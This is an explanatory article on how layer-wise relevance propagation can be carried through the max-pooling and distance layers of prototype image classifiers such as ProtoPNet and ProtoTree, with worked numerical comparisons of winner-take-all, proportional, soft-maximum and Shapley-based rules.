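# Relevance propagation through max pooling and distance layers in prototype networks

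## Prototype networks and layer-wise relevance propagation

A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with stored examples and adds up the matches. A network for birds might store one example of a woodpecker's head and another of its wing, and a new picture scores well as a woodpecker if it has parts similar to both. The examples come from training photographs, so a user can compare the two image parts and judge whether the match makes sense. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which was developed separately, takes an already trained network and passes one of its output scores backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of the score, called the pixel's relevance.

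Prototype networks use a heatmap to show which pixels produced a given match, but the heatmap is less precise than it looks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) could produce a finer map. However, its standard rules apply to layers that compute weighted sums, and the prototype layer computes distances instead.

### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

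The image first passes through a convolutional network, the backbone, which turns it into a grid of feature vectors. A 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each vector is called a latent patch, and each of its coordinates is a channel. Chen and colleagues used standard backbones (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and added two small convolutional layers on top. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, so every channel lies between 0 and 1.

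A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. ProtoPNet holds ten prototypes for each class, which makes 2,000 for the birds. For every prototype p and every latent patch z, the prototype layer computes the squared distance, a sum over the channels c:

d² = Σ_c (z_c − p_c)²

It then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives ε as 10⁻⁴. A perfect match then has a similarity of log(10,000), about 9.21, and the similarity falls steeply as the distance increases from zero.

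Each prototype now has a similarity map for the image, with 49 values, one per position. The network keeps only the largest value, called the similarity score. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. If ε is 10⁻⁴, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The squared distance for the wing is almost nine times that for the head, but its score is still about two thirds as high.

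A linear layer without a bias term turns the 2,000 similarity scores into one score per class. At the start of training, a prototype's weight is 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A later training stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a jay".

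During most of training, the prototypes are free vectors that match no image exactly. The training objective includes one term that encourages each image to have some latent patch near a prototype of its own class, and another that penalises patches close to prototypes of other classes. From time to time, the training procedure projects the prototypes, replacing each one with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. After projection, each prototype is the backbone's encoding of part of a particular training image.

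Chen and colleagues proved that moving the prototypes does not change a prediction if the moves are small enough and the two highest class scores differ by at least 2m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap exceeds 13.8 however small δ is, so the theorem covers only fairly confident predictions. In practice, the whole design reduced accuracy on the bird images by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same backbones without a prototype layer.

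Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, kept the latent patches and the prototypes but replaced the linear layer with a decision tree. Their model, ProtoTree, has one prototype at each internal node. It finds the smallest unsquared Euclidean distance d between that prototype and any latent patch, then sends the image right with probability exp(−d) and left with the remaining probability. Every image therefore follows all branches, and the prediction averages the leaves' class distributions, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. All classes share the prototypes, so the tree needs far fewer of them, about 200 for the birds after pruning. Projection happens once, after training, and can match a prototype to a patch from any class.

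Taking the smallest distance, as ProtoTree does, and taking the largest similarity, as ProtoPNet does, select the same patch for a given prototype, since both similarity functions fall as the distance grows. They fall at very different rates:

| Squared distance d² | ProtoPNet similarity (ε = 10⁻⁴) | ProtoTree similarity exp(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.73 |
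| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Papers give different formulas for ProtoTree's similarity function. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) uses a squared distance, exp(−d²), instead of exp(−d). Squaring the distance does not change which patch is most similar to the prototype, but it flattens the function near a match, so at d = 0.1 the similarity is 0.99 instead of 0.90. The difference affects any method that derives its relevance shares from the slope of the similarity function.

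### The upsampled heatmap

To show a user where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image by interpolation. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all pixels at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map. It creates the picture of the prototype itself by applying the same procedure to the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

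ProtoPNet enlarges the whole similarity map, including positions whose values never reached the classifier. Its heatmap can therefore highlight several places although only one counted towards the score. ProtoTree, as Xu-Darme and colleagues describe it, sets every position except the best match to zero before enlarging the map, so its heatmap shows a single blob.

Chen and colleagues contrast their model with methods that fit an explanation to a network after training, and they stress that ProtoPNet uses its explanations when it classifies. It does use the similarity scores, but the enlarged map plays no part in the classification and takes no account of what the backbone did to the pixels. Two backbones that produced the same 49 similarity values would yield the same heatmap, even if those values came from different parts of the image.

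One of the two faults that Gautam and colleagues identify in such heatmaps is that the grid is coarse. Each of its 49 values covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and interpolation can smooth the borders between squares but cannot add detail. One of their examples is a photograph of a horse on grass with the photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. The heatmap for one "horse" prototype marks that corner, but a user cannot tell whether the prototype matched the grass or the watermark.

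The other fault is that the enlarged map can put a match in the wrong place. A latent patch depends on every pixel in its receptive field, but enlarging the map assumes that a patch in the middle of the grid describes only the middle of the image. Receptive fields grow quickly with depth. Each 3 × 3 convolution adds one more position on every side, and each pooling layer that halves the grid doubles the number of pixels between neighbouring positions. In VGG-16, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used, the thirteen convolutions and five pooling layers give a receptive field 212 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. A central latent patch can therefore respond to almost anything in the picture, but the heatmap still places the match in the centre. Xu-Darme and colleagues make the same point about both models, and add that ProtoPNet's published code computes the receptive field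 but never uses it.

The receptive field contains every pixel that can affect the score, but pixels near its edge may have very little influence. The region that matters in practice, the effective receptive field, can be much smaller. Its size and shape depend on the backbone's weights and on the image, so interpolation cannot recover them. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured the resulting errors by deleting pixels and found that upsampled heatmaps were less faithful than maps that trace the score back through the backbone.

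### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a network's output score f(x) and traces it back to the input pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy. The central constraint is conservation, which requires the total relevance entering a layer from above to equal the total leaving it below. If this holds at every layer, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current that flows into each junction must also flow out of it.

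Most layers in a neural network compute weighted sums. Neuron i has an activation a_i and connects to neuron j in the next layer with weight w_ij, so its contribution to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij. The contributions to j add up to z_j. The basic rule of LRP divides the relevance of j among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed, and gives every input the total of what it receives from all the neurons above it:

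R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

If an output neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2, the inputs contribute 6 and −2. These sum to 4, which a ReLU activation function leaves unchanged because it only replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's relevance is therefore 4, and it is divided in proportion to the contributions. The first input receives (6/4) × 4 = 6 and the second receives (−2/4) × 4 = −2. The total is still 4, and the minus sign marks the second input as evidence against the output. If the same neuron were deeper inside a network and received only 2 units of relevance from above, its inputs would receive 3 and −1.

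Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that conservation holds exactly only when the neurons have no bias terms. With a bias of 1, the neuron in the example would output 5 while its inputs still received 6 and −2, and the bias would keep the remaining unit. The rule also fails when the contributions cancel out and z_j is zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs a little relevance too.

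A more serious limitation is that more than one rule can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score is divided according to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example above, this rule assigns 3 to the first input and 1 to the second. These also add up to 4, but the second input now appears to support an output that it reduced. They reject the rule as unrealistic for most classification problems, which is a judgement about meaning that does not follow from the conservation constraint.

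Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to give the propagation rules a firmer basis. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference input using its slopes there. If the function is zero at the reference input, called a root point, the approximation is a sum with one term per input variable. Each term is the slope for that variable times the difference between its value and its value at the root point, and can serve as the variable's relevance. This approach works badly for a whole deep network. Samek and colleagues explain that the gradient of such a network can resemble noise, and that a nearby root point may be an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but receives a very different score. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) therefore replaces the single intractable expansion with a simple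 one for each neuron.

The choice of root point determines the rule. The neuron in the example computes 3a₁ − 2a₂ wherever that is positive. Expanding around the origin gives the terms 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 and −2 × (1 − 0) = −2, which is the basic rule. Montavon and colleagues instead hold the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink the inputs with positive weights until the output reaches zero. In the example, this gives the root point (2/3, 1), and the terms become 3 × (2 − 2/3) = 4 and −2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the first input receives all the relevance. In general, this root point leads to a rule that divides relevance among only the positive contributions.

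Three different divisions of the same neuron's relevance, 6 and −2, 3 and 1, and 4 and 0, all conserve relevance for the same output. Deep Taylor decomposition makes the source of the disagreement explicit, because whoever uses it must choose a root point and can be asked to justify that choice. The derivation by Montavon and colleagues also requires biases that are zero or negative, and it approximates each neuron's relevance as its activation times a roughly constant factor.

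### Where the basic rule stops

Most of ProtoPNet poses no new problem for LRP. The final layer is a weighted sum without a bias, so the basic rule carries a class score back to the similarity scores, and each prototype receives its score times its weight. The backbone consists largely of convolutions, which are also weighted sums. The prototype layer between them computes a distance, a similarity and a maximum. Samek and colleagues note that LRP assumes a network of linear, ReLU and pooling layers, or a model converted into one. Gautam and colleagues had to add a rule to extend LRP to the prototype layer, and they named the resulting method Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP).

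Max pooling returns the largest of 49 values and has no weights for dividing relevance among their positions. Assigning all the relevance to the position with the largest value satisfies conservation, as does spreading it over the positions with the next-largest values.

The distance looks more promising because it is a sum over channels. One could treat the squared differences as contributions and the similarity function as the neuron's activation function. Suppose a latent patch and a prototype have two channels, which differ by 0.1 and 0.3. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.09, the squared distance is 0.10, and the similarity is about 2.40. The basic rule would give nine tenths of that similarity to the second channel, where the patch and the prototype differ most. Montavon and colleagues describe LRP for neurons whose activation function rises with the sum inside it, but ProtoPNet's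 similarity function falls as the sum grows, so a large contribution lowers the similarity.

The basic rule fails at a perfect match. When the finished network processes the photograph from which projection copied a prototype, every squared difference at the matching position is zero. The similarity score is at its maximum of 9.21, but the rule cannot distribute it because each share would be zero divided by zero.

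## Max pooling: which inputs receive the relevance

Relevance propagation first divides a class score among the prototypes at the final layer, then passes each prototype's share back through the max pooling layer and then the distance layer. Many backbones also contain max pooling layers. For example, each of the five in VGG-16 replaces every 2 × 2 block of a feature map with the block's largest value.

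Conservation allows any division of relevance among the inputs of a maximum (its pool), so a rule for this layer needs some other justification. The example used here is a pool with the values 4.0, 3.9, 0.1 and 0, and a relevance of 1 to divide among them.

### Winner-take-all

The winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the largest input, so the inputs in the example pool receive (1, 0, 0, 0). Montavon and colleagues report that Bach and colleagues used this rule in the original LRP paper. Later work kept it, including *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which used LRP to find classifiers that rely on accidental cues.

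The usual justification comes from the gradient. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applied LRP to text classifiers, compares the rule to how gradients pass through a maximum during training. A small increase in the 4.0 raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in the 3.9 has no effect. Near these values, the maximum therefore behaves like a weighted sum with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the basic rule for that sum gives all the relevance to the first input.

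Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for whole networks. If a network consists of linear, ReLU and max-pooling nodes, the basic rule combined with winner-take-all gives each input a relevance equal to its value times the gradient of the output. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reaches the same treatment of maxima by describing the backward pass as a game, in which the value-maximising move at a max-pooling node always leads to the largest input.

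### Shares in proportion to the activations

Montavon and colleagues recommend a different rule, which divides the relevance R of the maximum in proportion to the inputs x_j:

R_j = (x_j / Σ_i x_i) R

The example pool adds up to 8.0, so the shares are 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.

The basic rule gives the same formula if an average replaces the maximum in the backward pass. An average over N inputs is a weighted sum with weights 1/N, so each input contributes x_j / N, and N cancels when the rule divides by the total. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives this result for average pooling by deep Taylor decomposition. It models the relevance of the output as the average times a constant c and expands around the origin, which gives each input the term (c / N) x_j.

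This rule describes average pooling exactly, but the network uses max pooling. The example pool has an average of 2.0 and a maximum of 4.0, so the rule keeps the proportions of the inputs' contributions to the average and scales those contributions up to match the relevance the pool receives.

Montavon and colleagues recommend the proportional rule for all ℓp-pooling layers, a family with sum pooling and max pooling at its extremes. For non-negative inputs, an ℓp-pooling layer computes (Σ x_j^p)^(1/p), which is the sum at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Multiplying each input by the function's slope with respect to that input gives it a share of x_j^p / Σ x_i^p. The two largest inputs of the example receive 0.56 and 0.44 with p = 10, and 0.93 and 0.07 with p = 100. These shares match the proportional rule only at p = 1, and they approach winner-take-all as p grows.

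### Soft weights from a smooth maximum

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, derive a soft rule that favours the largest input without excluding the others. They needed it for clustering models, which compare distances to several cluster centres. The derivation starts from a smooth version of the maximum:

max^β(a) = (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β a_j)

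The positive number β sets how closely the function follows the true maximum. For the example pool, β = 10 gives 4.03.

The slope of this function with respect to a_j is

w_j = exp(β a_j) / Σ_i exp(β a_i)

These slopes are positive and add up to 1. Subtracting the same number t from every input lowers the output by t and leaves the slopes unchanged, because the common factor exp(−βt) cancels. The function is therefore exactly linear along this line, so the line is a good place to look for a root point.

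Kauffmann and colleagues approximate the relevance of the output as R = p (max^β(a) + θ), with constants p and θ. This expression reaches zero when t equals max^β(a) + θ. Every input is then the same distance t from its value at the root point, so each Taylor term is p w_j t, which equals w_j R. The share of an input is simply its slope:

R_j = exp(β a_j) / Σ_i exp(β a_i) · R

With β = 10, the four inputs in the example pool receive relevance shares of about 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the shares are 0.51, 0.47, 0.01 and 0.01. As β grows, the distribution approaches winner-take-all.

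For a minimum, the smooth function is −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β a_j), and the same steps give weights of exp(−β a_j) / Σ exp(−β a_i). If the four values in the example were distances and the layer returned the smallest, the shares at β = 10 would be (0, 0, 0.27, 0.73). Kauffmann and colleagues also prove that the relevance an input receives is approximately a linear function of its activation, and that the approximation improves as β grows. This approximate linearity allows deep Taylor decomposition to continue in the layer below.

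Taking the origin as the root point for the same smooth maximum leads back to the proportional rule. All the slopes there are 1/N, so the Taylor terms are a_j / N, in proportion to the activations. In the example, these terms add up to only 2.0. Adding the function's value at the origin, 0.14, still leaves almost half of the output of 4.03 unaccounted for. The root point that Kauffmann and colleagues chose leaves no such gap.

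Their clustering models are themselves soft. For a test on handwritten digits, they set β so that the highest assignment probability averaged 0.9, or 0.8 for the simplest model. ProtoPNet takes a hard maximum, which has no β, so applying the soft rule there requires choosing a value.

### DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and the reference input

DeepLIFT also passes contributions backwards through a network, but its contributions must add up to the difference between the output and its value on a reference input, such as a black image. If every input in the example pool has a reference value of 0, the maximum is 4.0 above its reference value. Contributions of (4.0, 0, 0, 0) and (2.0, 1.95, 0.05, 0) both add up to this difference, so the requirement, like conservation, does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs.

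Deep SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain. In its original formulation, it computes Shapley values for simple components, including max pooling, and passes them down through the network. For a max pool, an input's Shapley value is the change in the pool's output when that input switches from its reference value to its actual value, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be switched.

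In the example with a reference of 0, the three inputs of at least 0.1 split the first 0.1 of the maximum equally. The two inputs of at least 3.9 split the next 3.8 equally, and the input of 4.0 receives the last 0.1. The contributions are 2.03, 1.93, 0.03 and 0, and the shares are 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 and 0, very close to those of the proportional rule.

The reference can change this result completely. If every input has a reference value of 3.9, the output rises by only 0.1. The input of 4.0 causes that rise regardless of the order in which the inputs change, so it receives all the relevance. The choice of reference in Deep SHAP therefore affects how relevance is divided among the inputs to the maximum, as does the choice of root point in deep Taylor decomposition.

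### Near-ties and the argument for continuity

Suppose the second input rises from 3.9 to 4.1 and overtakes the first. The output increases by only 2.5%, from 4.0 to 4.1.

| Rule | Shares for 4.0, 3.9, 0.1, 0 | Shares for 4.0, 4.1, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Proportional | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.01, 0 |
| Soft, β = 10 | 0.73, 0.27, 0, 0 | 0.27, 0.73, 0, 0 |
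| Shapley, reference 0 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01, 0 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.01, 0 |

Winner-take-all moves all the relevance from one input to the other, and a change from 3.999 to 4.001 would have the same effect. The proportional and Shapley shares barely change. The soft shares also swap, but gradually, and they are equal when both inputs are 4.0. With a large β, the transition is steep enough to look like a jump. At β = 100, an input's share rises from 5% to 95% as the input goes from 0.03 below the other to 0.03 above it.

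Montavon and colleagues treat such jumps as a defect. They hold that two nearly equivalent data points should have nearly equivalent explanations if the prediction is continuous, as a maximum is. They measure discontinuity as the largest ratio between the change in an explanation and the change in the input. For winner-take-all, this ratio has no upper limit because the explanation jumps by the same amount however small the step across the tie.

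They illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs, which they build from ReLU neurons. Three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and half their sum is the larger input. Each layer is a weighted sum, so ordinary LRP rules apply.

For the inputs 4.0 and 3.9, the hidden neurons have the values 0.1, 0 and 7.9, and they pass on relevance of 0.05, 0 and 3.95. The basic rule gives the inputs 2.00 and −1.95 from the first neuron and 2.00 and 1.95 from the third. The totals are 4.0 and 0, so the larger input receives all the relevance (winner-take-all). The rule that uses only positive contributions gives the entire 0.05 to the first input, so the totals become 2.05 and 1.95. In general, this rule gives the smaller input half of its own value and the larger input the rest. These are the Shapley values for a reference of 0, and they change smoothly when the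 smaller input becomes the larger one.

Whether an explanation of a maximum jumps therefore depends on the propagation rule, even when the function and the network that computes it stay the same.

The argument for winner-take-all is that only the largest input determined the output. Replacing the 3.9 with 0 leaves the maximum at 4.0. A continuous rule has to give relevance to an input whose removal would not have changed the output. On this view, the jump is correct because the identity of the largest input changes abruptly at a tie.

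That argument has a weakness. Winner-take-all attributes the whole 4.0 to the largest input, but removing that input lowers the output only to 3.9. The output falls to 0.1 only if both large inputs are removed. A share of 1 therefore overstates how much the output depends on the winner. A share of 0.49 for the runner-up is also too high as a measure of what its removal alone would do, since the output would stay at 4.0.

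Winner-take-all identifies the input that supplied the value, whereas the proportional and Shapley shares describe which inputs kept the value high. A map that shows one of these accurately can mislead a reader who wants to know the other, so the choice of rule depends on the reader's question.

Gibaru and Nyiri calculate the size of the jump at the pixels. If two inputs of a maximum are tied, the jump at each pixel equals the relevance of the maximum times the difference between the shares that the two inputs would pass on to that pixel. There is no jump if the maximum carries no relevance or if both inputs lead to the same pixels in the same proportions. They also show that the positive-only rule stays continuous when a single ReLU neuron switches on or off, whereas the basic rule jumps. With the positive-only rule, changes of winner in the max-pooling layers are therefore the main remaining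 source of jumps.

They tested this on VGG-16, with winner-take-all in every pooling layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the map from the basic rule by 1.5% and the maps from five other rules by 0.06 to 0.11%. Changes of winner evidently had little effect on those five at this noise level, but a larger disturbance, such as shifting the photograph by a pixel, could change many more winners.

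### Exact ties, negative inputs and scale

When inputs tie exactly for the maximum, winner-take-all doesn't define which one receives the relevance. Software has to pick one, usually by its position in memory, which has nothing to do with the image. Gibaru and Nyiri treat the relevance at a tie as the whole range of values between the two possible choices. The proportional and soft rules give tied inputs equal shares.

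Ties are common inside a backbone because ReLU neurons output exactly zero when inactive. A 2 × 2 block of inactive neurons has four tied winners, but its output is zero, so it carries no relevance and the choice of winner does not matter. The proportional formula becomes zero divided by zero for such a block, so it needs the same small constant in the denominator as the basic rule.

Negative inputs are a problem only for the proportional rule. In a pool of −1, −2, −3 and −4, the maximum is −1, but it receives a share of 0.1 while −4 receives 0.4. Mixed signs can be worse. A pool of 2, −1, −0.9 and 0 sums to 0.1, so the shares are 20, −10, −9 and 0. These sum to 1, so conservation holds, but they have no sensible interpretation. Winner-take-all and the soft rule handle both pools because neither depends on the sign of the inputs.

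ProtoPNet avoids this problem where its pooling layers follow a ReLU. Its similarity values are also always positive, because d² + 1 is larger than d² + ε. Models that take the minimum of their distances, such as ProtoTree, also have non-negative inputs, but the proportional formula would then give the nearest patch the smallest share of the relevance.

The proportional rule depends on the ratios between inputs, and the soft rule depends on their differences. Adding 10 to every input in the example pool leaves the soft shares unchanged but flattens the proportional shares to 0.29, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.21. Multiplying the inputs by 10 instead leaves the proportional shares unchanged, but the soft rule at β = 10 then gives the winner more than 99.99% of the relevance. A value of β that suits one layer may therefore amount to winner-take-all in another with larger activations.

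### Evidence from pooling inside the backbone

Published experiments have tested these rules on pooling inside ordinary image classifiers, where each choice of a maximum has little effect. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 takes the maximum in about 800,000 blocks, and the candidates in each block are one pixel apart. Even at the fifth pooling layer, neighbouring positions are only 16 pixels apart and their receptive fields overlap heavily. Overlapping fields tend to make the jumps smaller, according to the formula of Gibaru and Nyiri.

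*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses the proportional rule in the backward pass of RectGrad, a gradient method that discards signals below a threshold. Thresholding makes RectGrad's maps rough, and applying the proportional rule in the pooling layers makes them smoother. However, a smoother map does not necessarily reflect the network's computation more accurately.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses a soft rule that replaces the hard choice in each max-pooling layer with softmax weights. It changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. Its temperature of 0.3 corresponds to 1/β, so β is about 3.3, and the two largest inputs of the example pool would receive weights of 0.58 and 0.42. It also softens the ReLU layers, with a temperature of 0.6. The result is a direction in pixel space comparable to a gradient,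 without LRP's guarantee of conservation.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 network, this single change reduced infidelity from 83.3 for the plain gradient to 6.0. Infidelity is an error measure that compares a map with the score's actual response to changes in the image. DeepLIFT, one of the comparison methods, had an infidelity of 73.2. The change also reduced sensitivity to small changes in the input from 0.95 for the plain gradient to 0.12. Focus, which measures how much of the map lies on image regions that show the target class, rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

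Across ResNet50 and VGG11, the softened version of a gradient method outperformed the original in 33 of 40 comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Without softening, the method is identical to the gradient for these networks, so the improvement in the single-pass maps comes from the softening.

The pooling layers' share of the effect is unclear. ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, but a ReLU after almost every convolution, so most of the effect in that network probably comes from the ReLU layers. Pooling may matter more in VGG11, which has five max-pooling layers, but the two temperatures changed together, so the effect of pooling can't be isolated.

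The rule for the weighted sums can matter a lot even when the pooling rule stays fixed. Gibaru and Nyiri used the winner-take-all rule for pooling throughout their comparison on VGG-16. They blurred square patches of 200 photographs, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two score curves. The area was 0.053 for the basic rule, barely better than −0.001 for a random map, and 0.431 for the positive-only rule. No published experiment appears to vary the pooling rule alone, so the recommendation of proportional shares inside a backbone rests mainly on the continuity argument.

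### The single winner in the similarity map

The maximum over the similarity map, by contrast, selects one location per prototype, and that location receives all of the prototype's relevance. Opposite edges of the 7 × 7 grid are 192 pixels apart in the image, so selecting a different location can move the whole explanation to another part of the photograph.

PRP uses a winner-take-all rule for max pooling. Gautam and colleagues set the relevance of a prototype to its similarity score and assign all of it to the position with the largest similarity, so the other 48 positions receive zero. PRP then divides the relevance among the channels of the patch at that position before passing it through the backbone.

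This choice follows the forward computation exactly, but it hides a second, nearly equal match. Suppose a prototype of a wing has a similarity of 4.0 at a bird's left wing and 3.9 at its right wing. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the corresponding squared distances are 0.0186 and 0.0206, a difference that a slight change in lighting might reverse. PRP starts only from the left wing, so a user could conclude that the network represented the right wing differently. An upsampled heatmap of the same image would mark both wings.

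A deletion test can mislead in the same situation. If the right wing's latent patch does not depend on the covered pixels, covering the left wing would reduce the score only to 3.9, because max pooling would select the right wing's patch instead. This small drop could make a correct PRP map look unfaithful.

PRP maps can still show several separate regions. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on traffic signs after adding a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to half of the stop signs in the training data. For one prototype, the PRP map of a test image marks both the square and the letters "ST". Both regions belong to a single match because they lie in the receptive field of the winning latent patch and contributed to its features. By contrast, two bright regions in an upsampled heatmap usually belong to different positions in the latent grid.

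The proportional rule would show both wings but also spread relevance over the background. If the other 47 positions each have a similarity of 0.5, the similarities in the map sum to 31.4. The two wings receive 13% and 12% of the relevance, and the remaining 75% goes to patches that barely resemble the prototype. Even if the background similarities are only 0.1, those patches receive 37% in total. The rule can therefore work reasonably in a pool of four but be a poor choice for a pool of 49.

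Applied to the similarities with β = 10, the soft rule concentrates the relevance on the two wings, at 0.73 and 0.27. The corresponding rule for a minimum, applied to the squared distances with the same β, gives the wings 0.505 and 0.495. This split is more even because the soft weights depend on the size of the gap, and the two squared distances differ by only 0.002. A soft PRP map would therefore depend on β and on whether the pooling comes before or after the conversion to similarities.

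Replacing max pooling in the network with a top-k layer, which averages the k largest similarities, would remove the mismatch between explanation and computation. With k = 2, the wing prototype would score 3.95, and the basic rule would give the wings 0.51 and 0.49 of the relevance, which would reflect their real contributions to the score. But an image with one clear wing would score only 2.25 if its next-best similarity were 0.5. The prototype would come to represent a part that should appear twice, which suits wings better than beaks. Relevance would also still jump when a third patch overtakes the second, although only about half of it would move.

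Average pooling over all 49 positions has no jump, but it changes the meaning of the score even more. The two-wing image would score 0.64, of which the two matches supply only 0.16. A large area of weak resemblance could outweigh an almost perfect match, and the prototype would measure how much of the image looks roughly like a wing. Either change would also require retraining at least the final layer, because its weights were trained on scores from the hard maximum.

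For an existing ProtoPNet, a user can inspect a second match without changing the pooling rule. The similarity map already contains this match's value of 3.9, and propagation through the layers below the pooling layer can start from its position. This produces a separate pixel map for the right wing, with a total relevance of 3.9. The label on this map would have to state that the match is present in the similarity map but did not contribute to the score.

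## Dividing a distance and dividing a similarity score among channels

Max pooling leaves a prototype's relevance at a position in the latent grid, and the next step divides it among the channels of the latent patch there. Two published rules for this step give nearly opposite results, as a small example with three channels shows:

p = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5)

z = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2)

The prototype p and the latent patch z differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.3 in their three channels. The squared differences, 0.01, 0 and 0.09, add up to a squared distance of 0.10. With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's similarity is log(1.10 / 0.1001), or about 2.40.

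The squared distance is a sum over channels, so it divides exactly into 10% for the first channel, none for the second and 90% for the third. The similarity falls as that sum grows, but it doesn't divide this way. The second channel matches perfectly and must have contributed to the similarity of 2.40, but no term in the formula represents its share.

### The distance rule for one-class models

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, derived a rule for dividing distances before they turned to the clustering models described above. Their subject was the one-class support vector machine, a model that learns from normal examples only and then flags inputs that look unusual. Training keeps some of the normal examples as support vectors u_j, each with a positive weight α_j. The model compares a new input x with all of them:

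g(x) = Σ_j α_j k(‖x − u_j‖)

The kernel k is a similarity function that falls with distance, so g is large for typical inputs and small for unusual ones.

To apply LRP, Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite this model as a network of layers, a step that later papers call neuralization. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, they define the outlier score as o(x) = −log g(x). The first layer of the equivalent network computes a distance to each support vector, adjusted for its weight:

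h_j = ‖x − u_j‖² / (2σ²) − log α_j

The second layer computes −log Σ_j exp(−h_j), a smooth minimum of these distances. The soft rule for a minimum then gives each support vector a share R_j of the outlier score, with most of the score going to the nearest ones.

To continue down to the input variables, they treat R_j as a rescaled distance, C_j ‖x − u_j‖² + D_j, with C_j and D_j roughly constant near the input. The distance rule is

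R_i = Σ_j [(x_i − u_ij)² / ‖x − u_j‖²] · (R_j − max(0, D_j))

Each support vector thus divides its relevance among the input variables in proportion to their squared differences, and the relevance of each variable is the sum of the shares it receives.

The derivation uses integrated gradients, which adds up a function's slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the input. Here the reference lies on the line between the support vector and the input, and it is the support vector if D_j is zero. In that case, the slope of C_j ‖x − u_j‖² with respect to variable i rises steadily from zero to 2C_j(x_i − u_ij), so its average is C_j(x_i − u_ij). Multiplying this average by the change in the variable, x_i − u_ij, gives C_j(x_i − u_ij)².

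If the constant D_j is negative, the relevance reaches zero before the line reaches the support vector. The reference moves to that zero point, and the proportions stay the same. If D_j is positive, some relevance remains even when the input equals the support vector. No variable can account for this remainder, so the rule leaves it undistributed. For example, the t-Student kernel 1/(a + ‖x − u‖²) with a = 1 and a single support vector of weight 1 gives an outlier score of 1 + ‖x − u‖². With p as the support vector and z as the input, the score is 1.10. The rule distributes 0.01, 0 and 0.09, and leaves the remaining 1 undistributed.

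The shares are also the same for other powers of the distance. ProtoTree uses the unsquared distance, which is 0.316 between p and z, and the rule would divide it into 0.032, 0 and 0.285.

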